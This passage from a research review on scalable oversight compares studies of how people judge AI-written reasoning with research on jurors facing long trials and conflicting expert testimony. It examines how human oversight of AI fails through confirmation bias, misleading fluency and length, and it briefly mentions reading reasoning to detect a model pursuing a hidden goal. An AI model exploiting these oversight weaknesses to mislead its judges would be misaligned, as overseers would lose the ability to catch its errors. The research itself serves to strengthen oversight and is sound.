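The participants also rated whether the material helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it 36% of the time and were right 67% of the time. Feeling that they understood was, if anything, associated with lower accuracy. In the experiment on interacting variables, people's confidence fell along with their performance, which suggests that judges might notice when they can't follow a problem. They may not notice when the text is fluent and seems to make sense.

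### Twenty minutes of research

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) tested the sandwiching design, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The results were encouraging. Even without extra time or internet access, people who chatted with an AI model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone.

In the *Confirmation bias* study, Recchia and colleagues found from the transcripts that people answering multiple-choice exam questions sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. People did best when they sent no messages. They may have asked more about harder questions, so this doesn't show that talking to the model made them less accurate. The pattern is also consistent with people answering a question themselves if they knew the answer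 and otherwise trusting the model.

People who correct a model only when they already know the answer, and otherwise accept what it says, can still raise accuracy, which can look like successful oversight. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 40% and has no idea about the rest. Together they get 82% right, which is better than either could do alone. But the person has accepted every mistake the model made on questions they couldn't already answer. As models improve, fewer of their mistakes will be on questions that people can already answer.

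The strategy doesn't explain all of the results in the 2022 study. Its other task was about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, so they couldn't have known the answers beforehand. Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the number of messages in that task.

They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, with 192 people, the model scored 75%. This was significantly better than the 69% scored by people who only chatted with it, but not significantly better than the 73% scored by people who first read arguments for both answers.

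The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 UK freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants estimated how likely each choice was to be correct, read an answer written by GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

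Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants spent around 1,700 hours on research in total, but neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time.

Research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had noticed some sign of error, but usually not enough to change their minds. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be correct.

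Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found any that existed. Recchia and colleagues' participants may have learned almost nothing from finding none, like a judge who samples 50 of 1,000 steps and finds nothing wrong. Experts reviewed the research questions that GPT-4 had written for the items it got wrong, and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

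Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Lack of knowledge could also explain much of it, since someone who knows no surgery may read a page that refutes the AI's answer without realising it. Recchia and colleagues also note that the effect may be weaker with expert judges or better methods of oversight.

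In either case, it isn't obvious that more time would help. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether extra time makes judges more or less accurate when their initial belief is wrong. This matters particularly for long arguments because, if length mainly slows people down, as the logic experiments suggested, the natural remedy is more time. But a judge who starts out trusting the AI might use it to become surer of a mistake.

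### Which steps matter?

A judge who can't check every step has to choose which ones to check. Even in Lim and colleagues' four-step solutions, participants agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a related skill, whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They took the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning up to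 that later sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it.

Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular answer was right on only 40% of questions. People who took longer over a question did no better. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

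The experiment tested whether people could tell which earlier sentence in the model's reasoning led it to write a later one, not whether they could follow school arithmetic. In one problem, a man called James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model wrote something else when that sentence was deleted. Deleting the more obvious choice, a sentence that restates the problem and includes the distance, made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question.

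Someone who chose the restatement was wrong about what influenced the model but right about the logic, since the length of each sprint does follow from the problem. A judge only needs the logic to decide whether an argument is valid, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author came up with it.

Levy and colleagues' result is more worrying for anyone who reads an AI system's reasoning to find out why it did something, for example to see whether it was pursuing a hidden goal. It also means judges shouldn't choose what to check based on their sense of which sentences influenced the model.

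### Longer reasoning

Today's models often produce reasoning that is much longer than most of the texts in these experiments. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who read an example with errors in it and tried to find them. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't trace its conclusions back to its premises. Models often correct themselves or switch approaches, so the premises for a step may be far from it in the text, or the model may have since revised them.

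Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many errors these users found, so the survey shows that long reasoning feels overwhelming but not how much it lowers accuracy. They then built a tool that marks suspicious steps and draws lines between each step and its premises. Sixteen people who tried it rated it highly for locating errors, but the study didn't measure their accuracy either. The tool's automatic checker caught 80% of the errors in 13 pieces of reasoning that averaged 156 sentences each. However, 69% of the steps it marked had no error, so users still had to decide which warnings to believe.

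One of their examples shows a kind of error that is easier to miss in a long text. DeepSeek-R1 was trying to find out how many times a baseball player batted in the 1977 season. Early on, it gave some statistics from memory and said it wasn't sure of them. Later it repeated them as established facts without having checked them. A judge who looked only at the later step would have no reason to suspect that the statistics began as a guess.

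No published experiment seems to have directly varied the length of AI-written reasoning and measured how well people judge it. Kim and colleagues varied length, but they used small language models as the checkers and tested only up to 13 statements. Lim and colleagues describe their tasks as varying in complexity, but the average length of their three problem types ranged only from 3.3 to 4.2 steps.

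Palod and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of length, by having one group read the model's full reasoning and another read a summary of it. Those who read the full reasoning were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for those who read the summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to length, because a summary also removes detail.

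Comparing different experiments doesn't help much either, because the subject seems to matter more than anything else and would hide any effect of length. Programmers were right 98% of the time about short programs, while clinicians were right 58% of the time about medical answers they spent half an hour on.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could write chains of 5, 50 and 500 equally simple deductions, like the ones in Kim and colleagues' logic puzzles, plant a single error in half of the chains, and ask people to judge whether a chain contains an error. Giving some participants a fixed time and others as long as they wanted would also show whether longer arguments make people less accurate or only slower.

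## Do jurors understand long and complex trials?

Jurors have to evaluate far longer arguments than anyone did in the experiments on AI-written reasoning. Their task is roughly the one a human judge would have in debate. They usually know little about the subject, they listen to opposing sides who choose what to dispute, and they have to give a verdict at the end.

Jury trials differ in some ways from a person judging an AI's argument. Twelve jurors usually decide together, and a trial judge excludes some evidence and explains the law. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case, so jurors who cannot follow the case at all should acquit. Confusion might therefore cause too many acquittals rather than random verdicts.

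Juries are hard to study mainly because researchers rarely know whether the defendant committed the crime. So they ask the trial judge what the verdict should have been, test whether jurors understood the case, or stage a mock trial in which some answers are clearly better than others.

### Agreement with the trial judge

*Trial Complexity* (Heuer and Penrod, 1994) reports an experiment in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in American state and federal courts. Heuer and Penrod randomly decided whether the jurors in each trial could take notes and whether they could put written questions to witnesses. Afterwards, 94% of the trial judges and 81% of the jurors returned questionnaires.

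The trial judges' answers showed that complex evidence, complex law and a large amount of information are three separate kinds of trial complexity. The last is the closest to length. None of the three was significantly related to how often the jury and the trial judge agreed on the verdict. Each affected how jurors assessed the trial, but none affected how satisfied jurors or trial judges were with the outcome.

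This is encouraging, but 160 trials are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's classic study of American juries, described in *How Judges View Civil Juries*, found that trial judges and juries agreed 78% of the time. If agreement was similar in Heuer and Penrod's trials, and half the trials were simple and half complex, a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the halves could be due to chance. If trial judges are right 90% of the time and juries make their mistakes independently of them, a ten-point drop in jury accuracy in complex trials would reduce agreement by only eight points, and a study of this size would probably not detect it.

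High agreement between trial judges and juries doesn't prove that their verdicts are accurate. A trial judge and a jury who each convicted 80% of defendants at random would agree 68% of the time. Even if both try hard, they may make the same mistake, because they hear the same witnesses and a convincing liar may fool them both. If complexity misled trial judges and juries in the same way, they would keep agreeing while both became less accurate.

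Disagreement between judge and jury is also hard to interpret, because a jury can understand a case and still want more proof than the judge does. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* repeated part of Kalven and Zeisel's study almost 50 years later and found essentially the same rate of agreement. When the evidence was of medium strength, judges tended to convict more often than juries.

### More plaintiffs, harder words

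Horowitz, ForsterLee and Brolly (1996) came closer to measuring accuracy. They showed adults who were eligible for jury service a videotape of a complex civil trial, and varied the amount of information separately from the complexity of the witnesses' language. Participants decided how much to blame the defendant and how much compensation to give each plaintiff. Some plaintiffs had worse injuries than others, so it was clear who should get more, even though there was no correct total.

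Adding plaintiffs made participants blame the defendant less, despite evidence to the contrary. This is odd, since having more plaintiffs doesn't make a defendant's conduct more excusable.

Complex language didn't affect what participants remembered, but it made them worse at matching compensation to injuries. They managed this only when there was both less information and simpler language. The results suggest that memory tests can overstate jurors' competence, since people may remember what a witness said and still be unable to use it.

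An experiment like this can't show what happens over several months. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* points out that a real trial is considerably longer than any simulation. Extra plaintiffs may also cause different problems from extra weeks of bank records. *Juror comprehension and complexity* (2001), which examines studies of three very different jury systems, argues that the usual measures of complexity are too crude for this reason. The problems jurors have often depend on the particular trial, and one problem tends to contribute to another.

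### The Maxwell case

In Britain, doubts about juries have centred on fraud. In 1996 a jury acquitted Kevin Maxwell, a son of the newspaper owner Robert Maxwell, of defrauding pensioners. Levi, a criminologist, wrote in *Times Higher Education* that a trial judge then cancelled a second trial, over an alleged £100 million fraud against banks, because it would be oppressive and because public prejudice against Maxwell was too strong. Levi also reported that some prosecutors and politicians wondered whether such cases could ever produce convictions. According to *Members of the jury* (Honess and Charman, 2002), acquittals like this one added to doubts about whether lay people could evaluate very complex evidence, and in 1998 the Home Office asked for views on replacing juries in serious fraud cases.

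But an acquittal is poor evidence of confusion, because the jury may have understood the case and found it weak. Honess, Levi and Charman investigated jurors' understanding in *Juror competence in processing complex information* (1998), using a simulation of the Maxwell trial in which participants did a series of tasks, including giving a verdict on Maxwell's guilt. The researchers analysed how participants reasoned about the prosecution and defence evidence, when they went beyond that evidence, and how well they understood it, as they explain in *Juror competence in serious frauds since Roskill* (2003).

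They concluded that non-specialist jurors can understand and evaluate the evidence in complex fraud trials, given "some screening and focused assistance". Screening removes some of the people who would struggle, so the conclusion doesn't apply to a jury picked at random and given no extra help.

### Twenty-one months on the Jubilee Line

A much longer trial, over contracts for extending London's Jubilee Line, gave researchers a rare chance to question real jurors. It was illegal to research how juries reach their verdicts, but these jurors could be questioned because their trial collapsed before they reached one. It ended in March 2005 after 21 months, at a cost of £60 million, according to *The verdict* (2007), a press report republished by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA).

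For *Report on Interviews with Jurors in the Jubilee Line Case*, Lloyd-Bostock (2005) interviewed 11 of the 12 original jurors for one to three hours each. Eight of them also attended a group session, where an official questioned them about the case. This was nearly five months after the trial ended, and they didn't have their notes.

As a group, the jurors did well. They remembered the charges, the issues, particular witnesses and the substance of their evidence. None reported trouble with the technical language, and one claimed to know more about construction than the barristers did. Their main complaint was that the evidence was tedious and repetitive. The documents filled 46 files, and one juror said the information wasn't difficult to understand, but that "the sheer volume" would be hard for anyone.

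This resembles the logic experiments, in which length mainly slowed people down. Still, the trial's length caused these jurors some problems. As later witnesses contradicted earlier ones, one juror had to look back through old notes much more often. Some found it confusing when witnesses appeared out of order, or when several barristers covered the same points for different defendants. Some also remembered the prosecution's five-day opening speech as lasting several weeks.

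Lloyd-Bostock warns that jurors who say they understood may not have understood. These jurors also had a reason to insist that they had, because newspapers had portrayed them as unable to follow the case. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people's sense of understanding was a poor guide to whether they were right. The group session is better evidence, but it mostly tested memory, and in Horowitz and colleagues' experiment people's memory did not decline even when their judgment got worse.

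The jurors also differed a lot in how well they understood the evidence. They consistently named the same four as having a particularly good grasp of it, and one or two as understanding less. One juror admitted relying on others who knew more about contracts. All the jurors said discussing the evidence had helped.

A jury is more likely than a single juror to include someone who can follow a difficult point. If only one person in five can follow it, a random jury of twelve has a 93% chance of including at least one who can. But the other jurors still have to recognise that this person is right, which may be hard if they can't follow the point themselves.

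The chief inspector who commissioned the interviews agreed that the jury had a good grasp of the evidence. According to the LCCSA report, he also thought that some cases may be too complex for the existing system, though not this one. In *Counsel*'s *Notes from the jury room (2)*, a juror from a different fraud trial questions how effective juries are in long and complex fraud trials, and suggests making such trials less adversarial.

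Lawyers can also make a trial longer on purpose. *The Lawyer*'s *Mind the two year gap* repeats a report that the defence in the Jubilee Line case insisted on going through 69 million pages of London Underground documents. It also quotes a former prosecutor who considers "muddying the waters" a legitimate defence technique. The jurors found the defence much harder to follow than the prosecution, and often couldn't see the point of its questions. This tactic makes sense for a side that wins whenever the jury is left in doubt. It would be less useful in a debate with a word limit and no burden of proof, where the judge has to pick one answer.

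### Notes and questions

Heuer and Penrod found that letting jurors ask questions helped most with complex evidence and law. They also found that special verdict forms, which have the jury answer specific questions about the case, helped more than having the judge comment on the evidence, summarise it or rely on standard instructions. These findings come from questionnaires, so they don't show that either measure led to more accurate verdicts.

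The Jubilee Line jurors asked a lot of questions. Extracts from the transcript contain around 25 notes from them, and one juror estimated having sent about 50. Later evidence would have answered some of the questions.

Outsiders can easily misread jurors' questions. After a juror sent a note asking about a "smokescreen", the defence suggested that the jury had not understood the issues. The juror later sent another note saying that the point of the questioning was now clear and apologising for interrupting. Lloyd-Bostock thinks the questions reveal little about how well the jury understood the case, because each one shows only that somebody was unsure at that moment.

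Four of the jurors took very full notes and three took few or none. Five also wrote down possible inconsistencies that they wanted to check. But they couldn't take their notes out of the courtroom, and they worried about missing something if they looked back at them during the evidence. One juror who highlighted documents instead of taking notes still showed good recall and understanding in the group session.

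The Scottish Government's review describes a relatively realistic mock-jury study in which jurors' own notes helped them remember the evidence as well as a full transcript did. The review suggests that a transcript may be too hard to navigate, especially on paper. A complete record of a long argument may therefore not help much unless people can find the relevant part. Someone judging an AI's argument could stop and search it, which jurors can't do while a witness is speaking.

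### Understanding the law

Jurors can follow all the evidence and still reach the wrong verdict if they misunderstand the law. The Jubilee Line jurors were unsure what the prosecution had to prove on one of the charges, and were waiting for the judge to explain it at the end of the trial.

They might not have understood the explanation. Mock jurors typically understand only 50% to 70% of standard legal instructions, according to a 2017 paper by Chantelle Baguley, Blake McKimmie and Barbara Masser, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*. The figure depends partly on whether researchers ask people to paraphrase the instructions or give them a multiple-choice test. Attempts to simplify the instructions have sometimes helped, but usually not by much.

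To find out why, Baguley and colleagues collected 121 instructions from 75 earlier studies with 12,184 participants, most of them university students. They classified each instruction by whether it mainly concerned reasons to convict, such as what counts as murder, or reasons to acquit, such as what counts as insanity. They then checked whether the verdicts leaned the same way as the instructions.

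Participants followed instructions more closely when the legal concepts were simpler and when the key principles came with less supplementary material. Simpler wording, shorter instructions and written copies made no clear difference. Difficult concepts were a bigger obstacle than length, much as people could not handle five interacting variables even on a single page.

The method is rather crude, because the instructions came from different experiments and jurors can lean toward the right verdict for the wrong reason. The result on wording seems to conflict with Horowitz and colleagues' finding that complex language impaired compensation decisions. The effect of wording may differ between legal instructions and witness testimony.

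Shortening instructions was also associated with harsher verdicts, whatever the instructions were about. Baguley and colleagues suggest that people who have less to consider may feel less doubt. If they are right, a short summary of a long argument could make a judge more confident without making them more accurate.

### Should trial judges decide complex fraud cases alone?

British governments have considered taking complex fraud cases away from juries for forty years. *Abolishing jury trial in complex fraud*, by Vickers, Baloch and Bacon, gives a history from the point of view of barristers who oppose the idea. In the 1980s the Roskill Committee proposed replacing the jury with a trial judge and two professional lay members, arguing that juries couldn't understand complex cases. Walter Merricks, a solicitor who dissented, called the evidence for this "only anecdotal and second-hand". In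 2003 Parliament passed a law allowing fraud trials without juries, but no government brought it into force. The House of Lords rejected another attempt in 2007, and Parliament repealed the law in 2012.

Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, revived the proposal in his July 2025 review of the criminal courts. It would cover fraud cases involving hidden dishonesty or complexity beyond the general public's understanding (Firth, 2025, *Judge or jury?*). According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), Leveson reasoned that huge amounts of digital evidence and intricate financial arrangements risk overwhelming jurors, and that a trial may be unfair if they can't assess the evidence.

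Jurors may also lose concentration during a long trial. In ICAEW's *Should lone judges replace juries in complex fraud trials*, a forensic accountant recalls giving evidence on a Friday afternoon, three or four weeks into a five-week trial, and doubts that every juror was still concentrating. But trial judges get tired too, and the Jubilee Line jurors said some of the barristers seemed to be asleep.

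In a debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026), Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, denied that the government thinks juries cannot follow complex fraud trials. She said the main issue was the burden on jurors, almost 3,000 of whom had sat in trials of more than six weeks in the previous two calendar years. The Jubilee Line interviews support her point about the burden. Nearly five months after the trial, seven of the eleven jurors still had problems at work, and one had lost their job.

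The government's factsheet on the *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) adds that trials without a jury should take at least 20% less time, and that judges, unlike juries, would give reasons for their verdicts. Reasons would make mistakes easier to find, because an appeal court can see from them whether the judge misread an important document. If a jury misread it, there would be no record of the mistake.

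Opponents reply that barristers must explain the evidence clearly whoever decides the case. Yasmin Qureshi, an MP and former prosecutor, told the committee that she had never seen a jury that looked confused or overwhelmed. She also cited criticism that the 20% estimate is highly uncertain, and pointed out that writing a reasoned judgment takes time. According to the *Law Gazette*, the barrister Jonathan Fisher argued in a government-commissioned review of fraud, published in July 2026, for keeping juries because they cope "when cases are properly managed and presented".

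Vickers and colleagues also cite a 2016 report in which the legal charity JUSTICE found no compelling evidence that juries can't understand complex trials. JUSTICE said the vast majority of these trials depend on questions of dishonesty, knowledge or participation. If so, the jury may only have to decide whether someone was lying, even when a case involves thousands of pages of accounts. Debate also relies on narrowing a dispute to a smaller question, which works less well if that question is itself technical, such as whether an accounting method was legitimate.

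Neither side has much evidence about whether jurors understand. A barrister can't tell by looking at jurors whether they follow the case, and the lack of evidence that juries fail is partly due to legal limits on studying them. In the early 1990s a royal commission recommended relaxing those limits, but a later review rejected this as too intrusive.

The Bill doesn't define "lengthy". A similar law in New Zealand applies only to trials that still seem likely to exceed 20 sitting days after all reasonable efforts to shorten them. It also requires the court to consider whether jurors will be able to perform their duties effectively.

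On 4 October 2026 the government dropped its plans for judge-alone trials for a wider range of crimes, but the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) confirmed that it was keeping such trials for technical and lengthy fraud cases. The fraud measure was still a proposal on 16 November, when the lawyer Chloe-Jane Belton discussed it in *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?* (2026). Belton says the key question is whether removing juries would reduce delays, rather than whether a judge can understand complex financial evidence better than a jury.

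## Can non-experts tell good expert testimony from bad?

Even a short trial can depend on questions that no juror knows how to answer. In the American lawsuits over whether the weed killer Roundup causes cancer, opposing scientists discussed experiments on rodents, studies of patients and statistical summaries of earlier research. Some juries found for the patients and others for the manufacturer. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) relates these cases to a puzzle that Judge Learned Hand raised in 1901. Courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, and then ask the same jurors which expert is right.

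Jurors can try to assess an expert's reasoning, for example by asking whether a study could support the conclusion the expert draws from it. Psychologists call this central processing. Jurors can also assess the expert, by looking at credentials, confidence, manner and who is paying. Psychologists call this peripheral processing. Relying on credentials is often sensible, since a biochemistry professor is more likely than a passer-by to be right about biochemistry. But credentials don't help people choose between two equally qualified experts, or between two copies of the same AI model arguing for opposite answers.

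### Jargon and credentials

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) studied when people fall back on credentials by showing 54 adults an hour-long video of a mock trial. The plaintiff claimed that workplace exposure to industrial chemicals (PCBs) had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him, and an epidemiologist testified for the company he was suing.

The researchers varied the biochemist's credentials and how technical his language was. He had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer articles. The plain version of his testimony referred to "liver disease", and the technical version to "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". The two versions were almost the same length, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. The experiment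 therefore did not test the effect of making an argument longer.

This is how many participants sided with the plaintiff:

| Biochemist's credentials | Technical language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive | 91% of 12 people | 64% of 14 people |
| Modest | 64% of 16 people | 83% of 12 people |

Impressive credentials seemed to help the biochemist when he used jargon, but not when he spoke plainly. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who can't follow an expert's testimony judge it by the expert's credentials instead.

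The verdicts are weak evidence for this. The groups were small, and the two figures for technical language correspond to 11 of 12 people and 10 of 16. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for the difference using Fisher's exact test, but that test gives about 0.18 for those counts, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

Participants also estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer, and these answers support the conclusion better. After technical testimony, the average estimate was 96% if the biochemist had impressive credentials and 49% if he had modest ones. After plain testimony, it was 53% with impressive credentials and 70% with modest ones. These results suggest that credentials matter more when the language is technical, but a sample of 54 is too small to show how much more.

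The design also leaves some doubt about the reason for this result. The company's expert always had excellent credentials, so participants who heard the modestly qualified biochemist may simply have sided with the better-qualified expert. Participants gave their verdicts without discussing the case or hearing cross-examination.

People in all four groups remembered the testimony well, answering an average of 7.3 out of ten true-or-false questions correctly. As in Horowitz and colleagues' experiment, they could remember testimony without being able to evaluate it well.

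Larger and more recent experiments have found less reliance on credentials. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) gave 1,853 mock jurors testimony about DNA that people leave behind when they touch things. The expert's level of education had no consistent effect on verdicts. The best predictor was how satisfying jurors found the explanation.

Stronger credentials can even make an expert less persuasive. In *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, participants were more likely to accept an insanity defence if the expert had a master's degree than if the expert had a PhD and years of experience. They may have suspected the more qualified expert of being a "hired gun".

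Relying on a satisfying explanation helps only if good explanations are more satisfying than bad ones. Gittings and colleagues treat satisfaction as a person's own belief that the explanation was good, whether or not experts would agree. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted an AI's answer much more often when they found its reasoning helpful, but they were no more accurate.

Real jurors seem to try to assess the content of expert testimony. Hans describes research by Shari Diamond and colleagues on 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Only 5.8% of the 257 questions they asked experts were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation.

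### Spotting a bad study

Someone with no scientific training might notice that an expert's study was badly designed. For example, a study of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats needs a control group of similar rats that don't receive the chemical. It should also avoid confounds (other differences between the groups that could explain the result) and experimenter bias (researchers' expectations affecting what they find).

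*I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) presented 223 people eligible for jury service with a simulated child sexual abuse case. The defence expert described his own study of witness memory, which was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound, or experimenter bias. Participants rated the sound study higher than the one with no control group, but not higher than the other two.

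The psychologist Margaret Kovera is more pessimistic in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. She says jurors in several studies, including one she published with McAuliff and Nunez in 2009, failed to recognise all three kinds of flaw.

If people notice missing control groups more easily, it may be because they have heard of control groups. Hans cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of one. A missing control group is an omission, the type of error that Park and colleagues' participants missed most often in AI-written reasoning. People can notice an omission only if they know what should be there, which is much of what specialist knowledge provides.

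Even a flaw that jurors notice may not change their verdict. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, signs of a study's quality had no effect on how guilty participants thought a defendant was. But the case summaries were short and contained no competing evidence, so they gave participants little to weigh the research against.

### Statistics and DNA

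Statistics often cause trouble because a number can be correct and easy to repeat but still hard to interpret. When DNA from a crime scene matches a suspect, an expert usually gives the random match probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person would also match. Hans describes two opposite mistakes people make with this probability.

Suppose the random match probability is 1%. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. If 1,000 people could have left the DNA, and nothing else distinguishes them, then about ten innocent people would match in addition to the person who left it, so the chance that the defendant left it is about 9%. The 99% figure would be right if the other evidence had already made it 50% likely that the defendant left the DNA.

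The opposite mistake is to ignore the match because other people would match too. In the same example, the match raises the probability from 0.1% to 9%. A juror can't interpret the 1% without combining it with the rest of the evidence, so checking that the expert calculated it correctly isn't enough.

Wording also matters. People find a probability of 0.001 more impressive than a frequency of 1 in 1,000, though the two are equal. Hans suggests that people may overlook the 1,000 and pay attention to the 1.

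In *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) studied a less familiar kind of DNA evidence, mitochondrial DNA, which comes only from the mother. A mitochondrial match is rarely as strong evidence of identity as a match with ordinary DNA. The researchers showed 480 people from a Delaware jury pool a videotaped robbery trial in which experts disagreed about this evidence. The participants then deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

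Dann and colleagues tested jurors on mitochondrial DNA, and most jurors answered most of the basic questions correctly. Ten of the juries had no special help, while others could take notes, send questions to experts, use a checklist or consult a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary. Jurors said all four kinds of help improved their understanding. From the test results, Dann and colleagues highlight the improvement from the notebooks, which let jurors look up a term or slide they had forgotten.

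Deliberation also helped, most of all for jurors with less formal education, who had understood less beforehand. Jurors who worried more about the dangers of science understood the evidence less well, but those who were more optimistic about the benefits of science did no better than others.

Jurors may also need less technical knowledge than the evidence seems to require. Hans describes Richard Lempert's review of 13 jury trials that were complex because of their length or subject. Lempert considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In a trade secrets case, the chemistry seemed to baffle the jurors, but with one exception their preferred verdicts were sensible, because a fair decision didn't require a chemist's understanding.

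### Does a second expert help?

Opposing experts are the closest human counterpart to AI debate. In theory, the second expert points out flaws that jurors can't find alone.

In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested whether members of the public could tell good expert testimony from bad. As Hans explains, participants read a summary of a trial in which the defence expert's evidence was either good or poor, and some also received testimony from an opposing expert. Participants could tell good evidence from poor to some extent, but the opposing testimony didn't make them any better at it. It made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's evidence was good.

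Jurors can become more sceptical of experts without getting better at telling good evidence from poor. Suppose they believe 70% of experts with good evidence and 50% of experts with poor evidence. If a second expert lowers both figures by 20 percentage points, jurors wrongly believe 30% of experts with poor evidence instead of 50%, but they wrongly reject 50% of experts with good evidence instead of 30%. If half of all experts have good evidence, jurors are right 60% of the time either way. Similarly, doubting two debaters equally doesn't help a judge choose between them.

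Levett notes in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* that an opposing expert may not help jurors judge the science, even by explaining exactly what is wrong with the first expert's methods. The Association for Psychological Science reports one exception, a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws and show how each one undermined the first expert's conclusion.

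Opposing experts have had clearer effects in studies of forensic evidence. Hans cites an experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett in which a defence expert cancelled out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying either that the print was too poor to use or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the general error rates of fingerprint analysis was less effective. Specific objections may work better because jurors can see how they affect the case. But cancelling out an expert's testimony improves accuracy only if the testimony was wrong.

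*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) is a better test of whether people can choose between opposing experts. The researchers played an audio recording of another trial about PCBs and cancer to 192 students, who made up 32 juries of six. One expert described a peer-reviewed study with a control group and a realistic way of giving rats the chemical. The other expert's study had no control group or peer review, and a less realistic method. The researchers gave both experts similar credentials and varied which side had the better study.

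Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified. For half the juries, the cross-examination also pointed out the flaws in the weaker study. The students rated each expert's credibility out of six before and after discussing the case:

| Flaws pointed out? | When rated | Better expert | Weaker expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 |
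| Yes | After discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 |
| No | Before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| No | After discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 |

When the cross-examination had addressed the flaws, discussion made students trust the better expert more and the weaker expert less, so they had become more discerning, not just more sceptical. When it had not, students initially rated the weaker expert slightly higher, and discussion had less effect.

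But only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that fitted the better study. The other 19 either agreed on the wrong verdict or failed to agree within half an hour. This is a poor result for a dispute with two experts and only a few flaws, though some juries might have reached the right verdict with more time.

About 80% of the students' comments about the experts were about the content of the testimony. Juries that spent more of their discussion on things like credentials and pay were more likely to reach the right verdict, though this result was only just statistically significant. Salerno and colleagues think these remarks helped students who already favoured the better expert win over those whom the science hadn't persuaded.

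A jury can also go wrong when no opposing expert testifies. In one of the trials that Lempert reviewed, several people with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the defence called nobody to explain that it varies between patients. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. A judge in an AI debate could be misled in the same way if a debater overlooks an objection and the judge takes the silence as agreement.

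### Cross-examination

Cross-examination lets a lawyer direct jurors' attention to a particular weakness, but this helps with only some flaws. According to the Association for Psychological Science, scientifically informed questions helped mock jurors recognise a missing control group. They didn't help when a study failed to measure what it was supposed to or a psychological test gave unreliable results.

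The lawyer also has to know which questions to ask. Kovera and colleagues gave lawyers a description of an opposing expert's study, which was either sound or flawed. The lawyers were as likely to question the validity of a sound study as of a flawed one. Whatever the study's quality, 95% said they would ask the trial judge to exclude the testimony. Most said they would routinely do this with any expert who didn't favour their case, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

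If lawyers object to everything, the court learns nothing from the fact that they object. The same would be true in a debate if both AI systems always claimed to have found a flaw. The judge would have to decide whether each objection was correct, which again requires some understanding of the subject.

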